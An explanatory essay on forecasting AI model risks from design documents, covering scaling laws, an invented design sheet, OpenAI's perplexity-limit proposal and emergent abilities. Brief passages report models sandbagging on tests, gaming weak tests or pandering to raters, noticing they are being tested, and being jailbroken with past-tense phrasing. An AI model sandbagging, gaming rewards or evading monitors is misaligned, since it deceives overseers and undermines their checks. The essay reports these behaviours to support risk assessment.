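# Forecasting the risks of large trained AI systems from their design documents

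## What the design documents of a trained model contain

Large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, are programs that get most of their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program does well at a task its developers have set. Before training starts, the developers write down the model's size and structure, the text it will learn from and the computing budget. They also write down which tools the finished product will have, the limits on those tools and who will use the product. A design document is any such description written before anyone trains or runs the system.

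Safety teams and regulators read such documents hoping to find signs of danger early. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A warning is more useful before that money is spent than after. How much warning the documents can give depends on how training works.

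### How training produces a model

Engineers write the architecture, which specifies the kinds of calculation the model performs and their order. Most leading models use the transformer, a layered network with an "attention" mechanism that picks out the parts of the input that matter most. Engineers also choose the data, the objective (the score that training tries to improve) and the code that runs the whole process. Neither the architecture nor the code contains a rule for translating French or finding a bug.

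The numbers that do this work are the weights, also called parameters, and they start out random. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of the same expert review, gives the example of a model that receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. The model answers with a probability for every possible token. If it gave probability p to the token that really came next, its error is −ln p: a probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one hundredth costs 4.61. The average over many tokens is the loss,

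L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and T for the number of tokens. The training code then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

with η as the size of the step. (Real training runs use refinements of this rule.) The code repeats the step on fresh text for weeks or months. Developers judge the result by the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on.

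In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and receives a score, and the code shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. On programming tasks, the score can come from an automatic test of the program. Both methods change the same weights as the earlier training, and engineers still don't write any rules into the model by hand.

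Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a paper on the legal terms attached to AI models, describes the weights as arrays of numbers that need separate software to run.

The rule that nobody writes the weights has a narrow exception. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent computes new weights and places them in small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to give them a skill such as addition. The agent reached a perfect practice score on addition in all five official sessions with each of two models, but on a tracking task it did so in only three of five sessions. The rest of each model's weights came from ordinary training.

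### Why there are no blueprints

The drawings of a bridge give the length and steel of each beam, so an engineer can calculate what load the beam will bear, and an inspector can check the finished structure against them. Some regulators ask for more with nuclear reactors. Bengio reports that they require operators to estimate the probability of accidents from mathematical models of the design, and to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million.

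The design documents for an AI model describe the process that will make it rather than the model itself. Bengio writes that state-of-the-art models "do not come with blueprints" because they acquire their capabilities mainly by learning, not from top-down design. Scientists' understanding of these models is more like their understanding of brains or cells than of aeroplanes or power plants, so computer scientists cannot currently guarantee that any such system will never do a particular harmful thing.

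*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) points out that researchers understand the single units of a network perfectly, since people built them. They understand less about what billions of units do together, which they more often discover than engineer. The paper's example is the ability of transformer models to copy strings from earlier in a text. Researchers first noticed this in the models' output and only later found the parts of the network responsible.

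The same paper describes a thought experiment in which a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model with a new architecture that beats its predecessors on most tests. Everyone knows the make-up of its training data, but nobody can afford to train it again, and scaled-down versions lack its interesting behaviours. Researchers then have much of what a design document would contain, but they still have to observe the model to find out what it does. Holtzman and colleagues note that these researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run a model as often as they like under identical conditions, but this is possible only once the model exists.

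### An invented design sheet

Real design documents vary a good deal. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, describe two common formats. A model card is a short document on intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations, and a technical report is a longer document that some developers publish with a new model. They used public documents like these to infer the risks of five commercial products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. They also used evaluations, which are tests of the trained model. An assessor working before training has no such tests and must rely on evaluations of similar, older models.

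The following sheet describes an invented product, but a developer could write down entries of this kind before training.

| Item | Entry in the invented sheet |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, in a transformer that uses all of them for every token |
| Pretraining data | 16 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and program code |
| Training compute | about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining |
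| Post-training | examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with automatic tests as the score |
| Behaviour specification | follow the user's instructions, refuse to help with attacks, ask before deleting anything |
| Tools and permissions | a command line and access to the web |
| Safeguards | a filter on requests and answers, a log of all commands |
| Intended users | professional software developers |

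The parameter count is how many numbers training will set, and it determines what hardware the model needs. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory, so few people could run a stolen copy. The model's abilities can still spread to smaller models through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable small models from as few as 1,000 such examples.

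**Tokens and compute.** By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 400 billion × 16 trillion gives the 3.8 × 10^25 operations in the sheet. The largest publicly reported training run of 2023 used 10^25. The compute figure alone doesn't show the model's size or how much text it was trained on, because a model half the size trained on twice the text would use the same compute. Together, the parameter, token and compute counts can be used to forecast the model's loss with a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs. They don't cover what happens after pretraining. Bengio's interim review found that many post-training methods raised the score on a given test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase.

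**Data sources** determine what the model can learn directly, and omissions matter as much as contents. For example, experiments have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. A source can also affect performance outside its subject. Research that Bengio cites found that training on program code improved performance on ordinary language tasks as much as doubling the language data did. A description such as "web pages, books, scientific papers and program code" gives little detail, and companies usually keep the rest private, partly for commercial reasons and partly for security.

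**Post-training objectives.** In the invented sheet, training rewards the model for writing programs that pass their tests. The developers want working software, but a program can pass a weak test without doing its job. Chatbots have shown a similar gap between reward and goal. Those rewarded for the approval of human raters have learned to pander to users' opinions at the expense of truth.

The **behaviour specification** is the developer's statement of how the model ought to act. Testers judge the model against it, and the people who prepare the training examples work from it. Training does not put it into the weights as an explicit rule. The human guidance in post-training is tiny beside the trillions of tokens in pretraining, and it does not carry over to every kind of input. For example, safeguards that hold in English can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training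 data. An instruction such as "Ask before deleting anything" is therefore an aim, and the document gives no failure rate for it.

**Tools and permissions.** This part of the file is the closest to an engineering drawing. Ordinary software enforces permissions, so an assessor can read off what the system could touch. A system without a command line, for example, cannot run a command. The invented sheet grants a command line, which can start any program on the machine, and web access, which leads to other people's computers, so the list of possible actions has no obvious end. An entry such as "command line, in a closed container with no stored passwords" would let an assessor rule out far more.

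**Safeguards.** The sheet lists the layers of protection, so a reader can check whether any obvious layer is missing. For instance, no user has to approve a command before the system runs it. The sheet doesn't show how often each layer fails. People have bypassed the safety training of existing models by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that no developer is likely to have foreseen from the design alone.

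The entry on intended users identifies whom the developer had in mind. Sherman and Eisenberg argue that a risk profile must cover adverse outcomes from any use of a system, intended or not, which is surely right for a general-purpose model. A tool that helps professionals repair software can also help a thief find weaknesses in it. The entry does help an assessor estimate how many people the system will expose to risk, since a service for a few thousand companies exposes fewer people than a free website.

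Even with a far more detailed sheet, some capabilities would come as a surprise. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are "hard to predict, even with full information about the training setup". Researchers disagree about how common they are and to what extent improved methods could make them predictable.

### Capability, propensity, hazard and risk

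A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trying. All three conditions affect performance. Users have gotten better answers from finished models by asking them to think step by step, and a web browser lets the same model do more. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability on tests, a pattern known as sandbagging. As Bengio explains, researchers cannot observe a capability directly and must infer it from behaviour in many situations, and the field has no agreed definition of the word.

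A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Holtzman and colleagues offer a way to make this exact. They treat a model M as a function that takes an input X and some randomness R and returns an output. A behaviour B takes the same input and returns one feature of the output, such as the probability that a picture contains a dog. The worth of B as an explanation is the number of bits of uncertainty about the output that it removes:

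I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X)),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A propensity is a behaviour in this sense, and to forecast one from design documents is to write down B before M exists.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk also takes into account how likely and how severe the harm is. The glossary of the 2026 review uses the broader phrase "any event or activity" for a hazard, but a state is easier to look for in design documents.

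The invented model can write a command that empties a database, which is a capability. If it tends to delete old records when they make a test fail, that is a propensity. If a customer has left the password to a live database on the machine, the system is in a hazardous state, whether or not anything happens. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often each kind of failure occurs and how much harm it does. If one session in a million ends with the loss of a customer's data, and the service runs two million sessions a day, the developer should expect two such losses a day. A rarer failure could be a greater risk if it did more harm.

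### From the budget to a judgement

An assessor reasons from the sheet to a judgement in several steps. The first is to estimate the loss from the training budget, and the second is to infer from the loss, with much less certainty, which abilities the model will have. The training data and rewards give grounds for expecting some behaviours over others. The assessor then considers the abilities and behaviours together with the tools, permissions, safeguards and users, and lists the hazards of the whole system. Finally, someone has to judge how likely and how severe the harms are, and whether to go ahead. Laws in some places require developers to hand over part of the material for this assessment.

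Some steps in the forecast rest on better evidence than others. The first inference uses formulas fitted to past training runs, while Sherman and Eisenberg concede that the search for risk scenarios depends on expert opinion and leaves much room for subjectivity. A wrong guess about abilities will also distort the list of hazards. Still, the assessor can identify some risks without every earlier answer. The sheet clearly shows that the invented system connects a command line to the open web with no human approval in between, which is a reason for concern at almost any level of ability that 3.8 × 10^25 operations might produce.

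## Predicting loss from the training budget

Forecasting the loss is the part of a risk assessment closest to ordinary engineering. It requires a scaling law and two numbers from the design sheet, the parameter count N and the token count D.

### Counting the operations

For each token, a transformer multiplies almost every weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network to adjust the weights takes about four more. Hence the rule of thumb for the training compute C:

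C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out smaller items, such as the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gives a fuller count of the operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The totals ranged from 1% below the rule's estimates to 10% above them, an error too small to matter for the loss. The invented sheet's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations comes from this rule, so it is accurate enough.

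The sheet's transformer uses all its weights for every token, but many recent models do not. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 80 billion are active at a time, as Exame reported in *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). For such a model, N in the compute rule is the number of active parameters. An assessor who used all 2.8 trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of 35.

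### From size and text to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a scaling law to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, a reader who sees "she ordered a cup of" can't be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and its training text grow.

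The values come from the fit. Theory for much simpler networks suggests a size exponent of about one half, but Hoffmann and colleagues found lower exponents, so real models improve more slowly. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For the invented sheet this gives

size term: 406.4 / (4 × 10^11)^0.34 ≈ 0.046

data term: 410.7 / (1.6 × 10^13)^0.28 ≈ 0.082

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.082 ≈ 1.82.

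The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here about 6.2. The model's average uncertainty about the next token would be the same as in a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

If the developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and training text, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 1.3 trillion parameters and 51 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.031 and the data term to 0.060, so the loss is about 1.78 and the perplexity about 5.9.

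A small reduction in loss can matter a good deal, even when it takes ten times the computing. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, with 0.25 of that due to too little text, and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, though the formula doesn't predict which abilities would improve.

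Finding the best split of a fixed budget is a short exercise in calculus. One replaces D with C/(6N) in the formula, differentiates with respect to N and sets the result to zero. At the minimum,

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) extends the derivation to the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so the best ratio hardly changes with the budget. In practice it is about 20 tokens per parameter.

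Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues reached a very different answer, advising developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. The error came from their small runs. Developers normally shrink the training steps as a run nears its planned end, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team gave every model the same long schedule and also measured the loss partway through, when the steps were still large. Those measurements made short training look worse than it was. Many developers followed the advice and trained their largest models, including some of the most expensive of the time, on about 300 billion tokens.

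Even a correct ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Small models cost less to run, so developers often train them for far longer than the ratio suggests. Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The invented sheet's 40 tokens per parameter is close to the usual advice.

### How much depends on the fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the published constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

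They found two faults in the original fit. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the team's lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also printed β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. For the invented sheet, the rounding alone adds about 0.01 to the predicted loss. The narrow error bars should have been a warning, because the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

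The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web pages, and obtained E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. The table applies all three sets of constants to the sheet.

| Source of the constants | Loss for the sheet | Loss with ten times the compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
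| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.82 | 1.78 | 0.04 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.89 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (C4 text) | 1.94 | 1.92 | 0.03 |

Most of the gap between 1.82 and 1.89 comes from the floor, E. The re-estimated fit raises E by 0.13 and lowers the data term by 0.05. For a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which is within the range of the original experiments, the two fits differ by only about 0.02 (using unrounded constants), because the original fit's larger data term nearly offsets its lower floor. The difference grows as the data term shrinks, and nobody can measure the floor directly.

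Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, the loss floor. Under their constants, ten times the compute would lower the invented model's loss by slightly less than 0.03. An assessor can still be more confident about this improvement than about the loss itself, because an error in E shifts both forecasts by the same amount.

The two fits imply opposite changes to the sheet's split between parameters and tokens. For the sheet's budget, the predicted loss is lowest at about 215 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens with the published constants, and at about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens with the re-estimated ones. But switching to the better split would lower the loss by only about 0.002 with the published constants and about 0.001 with the re-estimated ones. Near the optimum, the compute figure alone therefore gives almost as good a forecast of the loss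 as the full sheet. The forecast from compute is less accurate for a small model trained for a long time, such as LLaMA-3 8B, whose loss by the re-estimated formula is about 0.05 above the lowest achievable with the same compute.

A more serious doubt is whether the formula holds so far beyond the runs it was fitted to. The invented model has about 25 times the parameters of the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments and would learn from 32 times as much text as the longest run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula over such gaps by fitting it to the runs in the same data that used less compute and predicting those that used more. The formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its forecasts got worse the further the predicted runs were from those used for the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a bend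 in the data that made projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones, but they left it for later work.

An outside assessor who has only the sheet should therefore treat 1.8 to 1.95 as a reasonable range for the loss. This range applies only to text like that used in the original experiments.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

A developer can do much better, because it can train small models with its own data and methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case. The company trained a series of small models in the same way as it planned to train GPT-4, none with more than one ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted

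L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative and c is again a floor. It made the prediction shortly after the big run had started, without using any partial results from it. By the company's account the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy".

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It didn't publish GPT-4's size, compute, data or training method, and the chart in its report shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders could see that GPT-4's loss lay on the predicted curve but could not repeat the calculation.

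*nanoLM* (2023) gave a more open demonstration on a smaller scale. It used models of 38 million to 1.7 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 26-billion-parameter model after 7,000 training steps. It also used models of up to 3.4 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 52-billion-parameter model after 10,000 steps. Both forecasts succeeded, though each target model was only about 15 times the size of the largest model used to predict its loss.

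These results suggest that adding the losses of the developer's own small runs, and the curve fitted to them, would improve the invented sheet considerably, since one company's fit may not hold for another. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model (a model after pretraining but before post-training) than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. The claim, which Mint reported in *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, rests on private comparisons by an interested party. If it is even roughly right, a threshold based on the number of training operations, which some laws use, can separate two equally good base models.

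### "Perplexity and Intelligence"

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss as a yardstick in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The essay argues that the many techniques of AI development mostly draw out an intelligence that pretraining has already created. If so, a measure of pretraining should remain useful after particular tests have become too easy. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-4 could already pass most of the tests used when those two models were released.

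Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of company code that the models have not trained on, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki starts with GPT-3.5 because the text earlier models trained on made code a poor test of their general ability.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
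|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning, which led to later reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | recent models | "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a model he doesn't name | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | further transformative capabilities, of a kind he cannot name |

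The main text doesn't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%. The figure for the 0.76 model is about 47%, and the window at the bottom of the table is centred on one half. (These are geometric means, which a few very bad guesses pull down sharply.)

Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, but he still wants developers to agree on limits. He proposes an industry standard that would set a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and state what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. He also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and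 to have teams attack the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses the models.

Pachocki's essay gives two reasons for urgency. He expects that as the loss falls, the main methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will more often detect that they are being tested. He also thinks that AI systems could produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as they did in mathematics. He attributes the steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models.

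Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal the same day, according to Reuters. But the essay doesn't set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS pointed out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't say that development should stop there.

### Could the loss serve as a common limit?

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute, because loss also reflects improvements in methods. For this reason, one employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and broadly favours the measure himself.

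Comparison between companies is harder. Models differ in their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a page into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 800. Two models that predict the page equally well overall might then have losses of 0.80 and 1.00 per token. Suleyman has suggested reporting bits per byte,

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes),

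which is the same for both models. It doesn't remove the effect of the test text. On web pages Chinchilla needed 0.667 bits per byte, but on code from the website GitHub it needed only 0.337, in the measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues. Code is simply more predictable. So the forecast of 1.82 for the invented sheet doesn't mean that the model would be worse than GPT-3.5 at 0.99, and there is no way to place the sheet on OpenAI's scale without OpenAI's test set.

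Training data can distort the comparison too. A company that trained on less code would score worse on OpenAI's test and could stay within a limit while its model became very capable in, for example, biology. Using several test sets on different subjects would make this harder, and the proposal allows that.

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. This makes the number chosen for a limit arbitrary, but I don't think it rules out having one. A limit can work as a checkpoint even if nobody knows what lies beyond it.

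A developer just short of the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute it, and the essay offers no evidence that would settle whether 0.70 is safer than 0.72.

The unknown floor makes the choice harder still. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near the floor to accompany larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

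The strongest objection comes from OpenAI's own chart, where Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and to models that reason at length before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have allowed almost all of those gains. A limit on loss can therefore only supplement direct tests of what the finished system can do.

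Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, the loss per token would rise and hide some of the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

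Outsiders cannot resolve such questions, because the test set is private code and the base models are not public. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the test set secret, since a developer could train on it and get a low loss without having a better model. So far Microsoft is the only outside company to have used it. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its new base model on the test set with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore compare results if they share a test, but this comparison doesn't verify OpenAI's figures for its own models. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI.

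Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too, though he thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until mid-December, after its stock-market flotation. Each company would still be evaluating its own models. An independent body could test every developer's base model on a secret collection of text, but developers would have to give it access to models they now keep private.

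## Predicting particular abilities from loss

An assessor who has forecast a loss of 1.8 to 1.95 for the invented model still has to work out whether the model could find a security hole in a bank's software. The assessor can infer this from the loss or directly from the compute, but the formulas for this step are much less reliable than the scaling laws for loss.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the standard description of this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. As models grow, their loss, which is their average error over a broad range of text, falls smoothly, and their scores on many tasks tend to rise. But any single task is a tiny part of what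 a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the loss hardly changes.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of an ability that improves abruptly as models grow. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Someone who had only the small versions would have seen almost no progress over several orders of magnitude. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google's programming models showed a less dramatic jump. The share of generated programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the model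 roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for it. To show this, Ganguli's team gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and had the models predict who would offend again. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built for this purpose. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92. The researchers don't think anyone should use language models for this. They chose the task because a general text predictor had picked up a harmful skill, along with a bias, that would not have appeared on any list of intended uses.

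### Sudden jumps and how researchers score them

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, which they call emergent. On a chart of score against training compute, the line is flat near the level of random guessing and then rises sharply, so extending the flat part underestimates the scores of larger models.

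Even people who know a design very well can misjudge which abilities it will gain with scale. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense a word has in a sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no such change of architecture, and it scored well above chance, which showed that the design was adequate and GPT-3 had been too small.

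The amount of training compute at which an ability appears varies between models. GPT-3 began to succeed on a set of arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to reduce the compute needed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the model's loss on the tokens of a correct answer is ℓ. It then gives each correct token a probability of about p = e^(−ℓ). If the answer has n tokens and the scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, the chance of success is

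p^n = e^(−nℓ).

For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

A series of models whose accuracy per token improves from 0.70 to 0.80 looks incapable throughout. The next models, which improve from 0.90 to 0.99, seem to make a breakthrough, although the gain per token is about the same. The size of the test also matters, because a model at 0.70 would probably score zero on 100 questions, and the researcher would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

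The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but they are not, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this but found that real models behaved much as the formula predicts. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the models showed a jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct them, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

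"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many reported cases of emergence. Over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. The jumps in LaMDA's scores under the second rule disappeared when the paper used the Brier score instead, which measures how far the probabilities the model assigns are from the truth.

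Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear. Other scientists similarly told Quanta Magazine that the work of Schaeffer's team doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

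The scoring argument explains how a model can suddenly start to add correctly when the skill was building up gradually across model sizes. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice for a risk assessment. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and an attack on a computer system usually fails if a single step fails. Gradual progress in the individual steps can therefore produce a sudden change in what people can do with the model.

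### Why the date remains hard to forecast

The scaling laws predict the average loss over all kinds of text, while success at a task depends on the loss on a few particular tokens. With ten times the compute, the invented model's average loss would fall by 0.03 to 0.04. If the loss on each token of a 20-token answer also fell by 0.035, the success rate would double, because e^(20 × 0.035) is about 2. A rise from 1% to 2% would probably go unnoticed, but a rise from 30% to 60% could make an unreliable ability useful or dangerous. The average loss doesn't show which rise to expect, and the loss on the answer tokens may fall much faster or more slowly than the average.

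A developer can measure the probability per token on small models and extrapolate it, but small errors in that forecast become large errors in the predicted success rate for a whole answer. If the forecast is 0.95 per token and could be off by 0.02 either way, the success rate on a 20-token answer could be anything from 23% to 54%. On a 100-token answer, the range is 0.07% to nearly 5%.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can detect very low success rates and so makes the chance of solving a given problem predictable from small models. This helps only if someone has already thought of the problem, and the recidivism experiment shows how easily a whole field of ability can be overlooked.

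Whether a model acquires a skill can also depend on chance, through the "seed" that sets its random starting weights. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models that were trained on addition from different seeds, then tested on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see performance rise smoothly with size or jump suddenly, depending on the seeds.

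*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar during training, using Pythia language models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed. The paper also cites earlier results in which larger models succeeded with more of their seeds, so the effect may be weaker in very large models. The invented model is almost a thousand times the size of the largest Pythia model tested. If seeds still mattered at that scale, two training runs from the same design sheet could produce models with different abilities, and hardly anyone could afford the repeated runs needed to check.

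### How often test scores follow a formula

None of this stops researchers from fitting curves to test scores, and sometimes the curves work well. The usual method has two stages: predict the loss from the compute, then convert the loss into a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found it better to go straight from compute to score, because the errors of two stages add up. The team, at Apple, used

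−ln Q = A/C^α,

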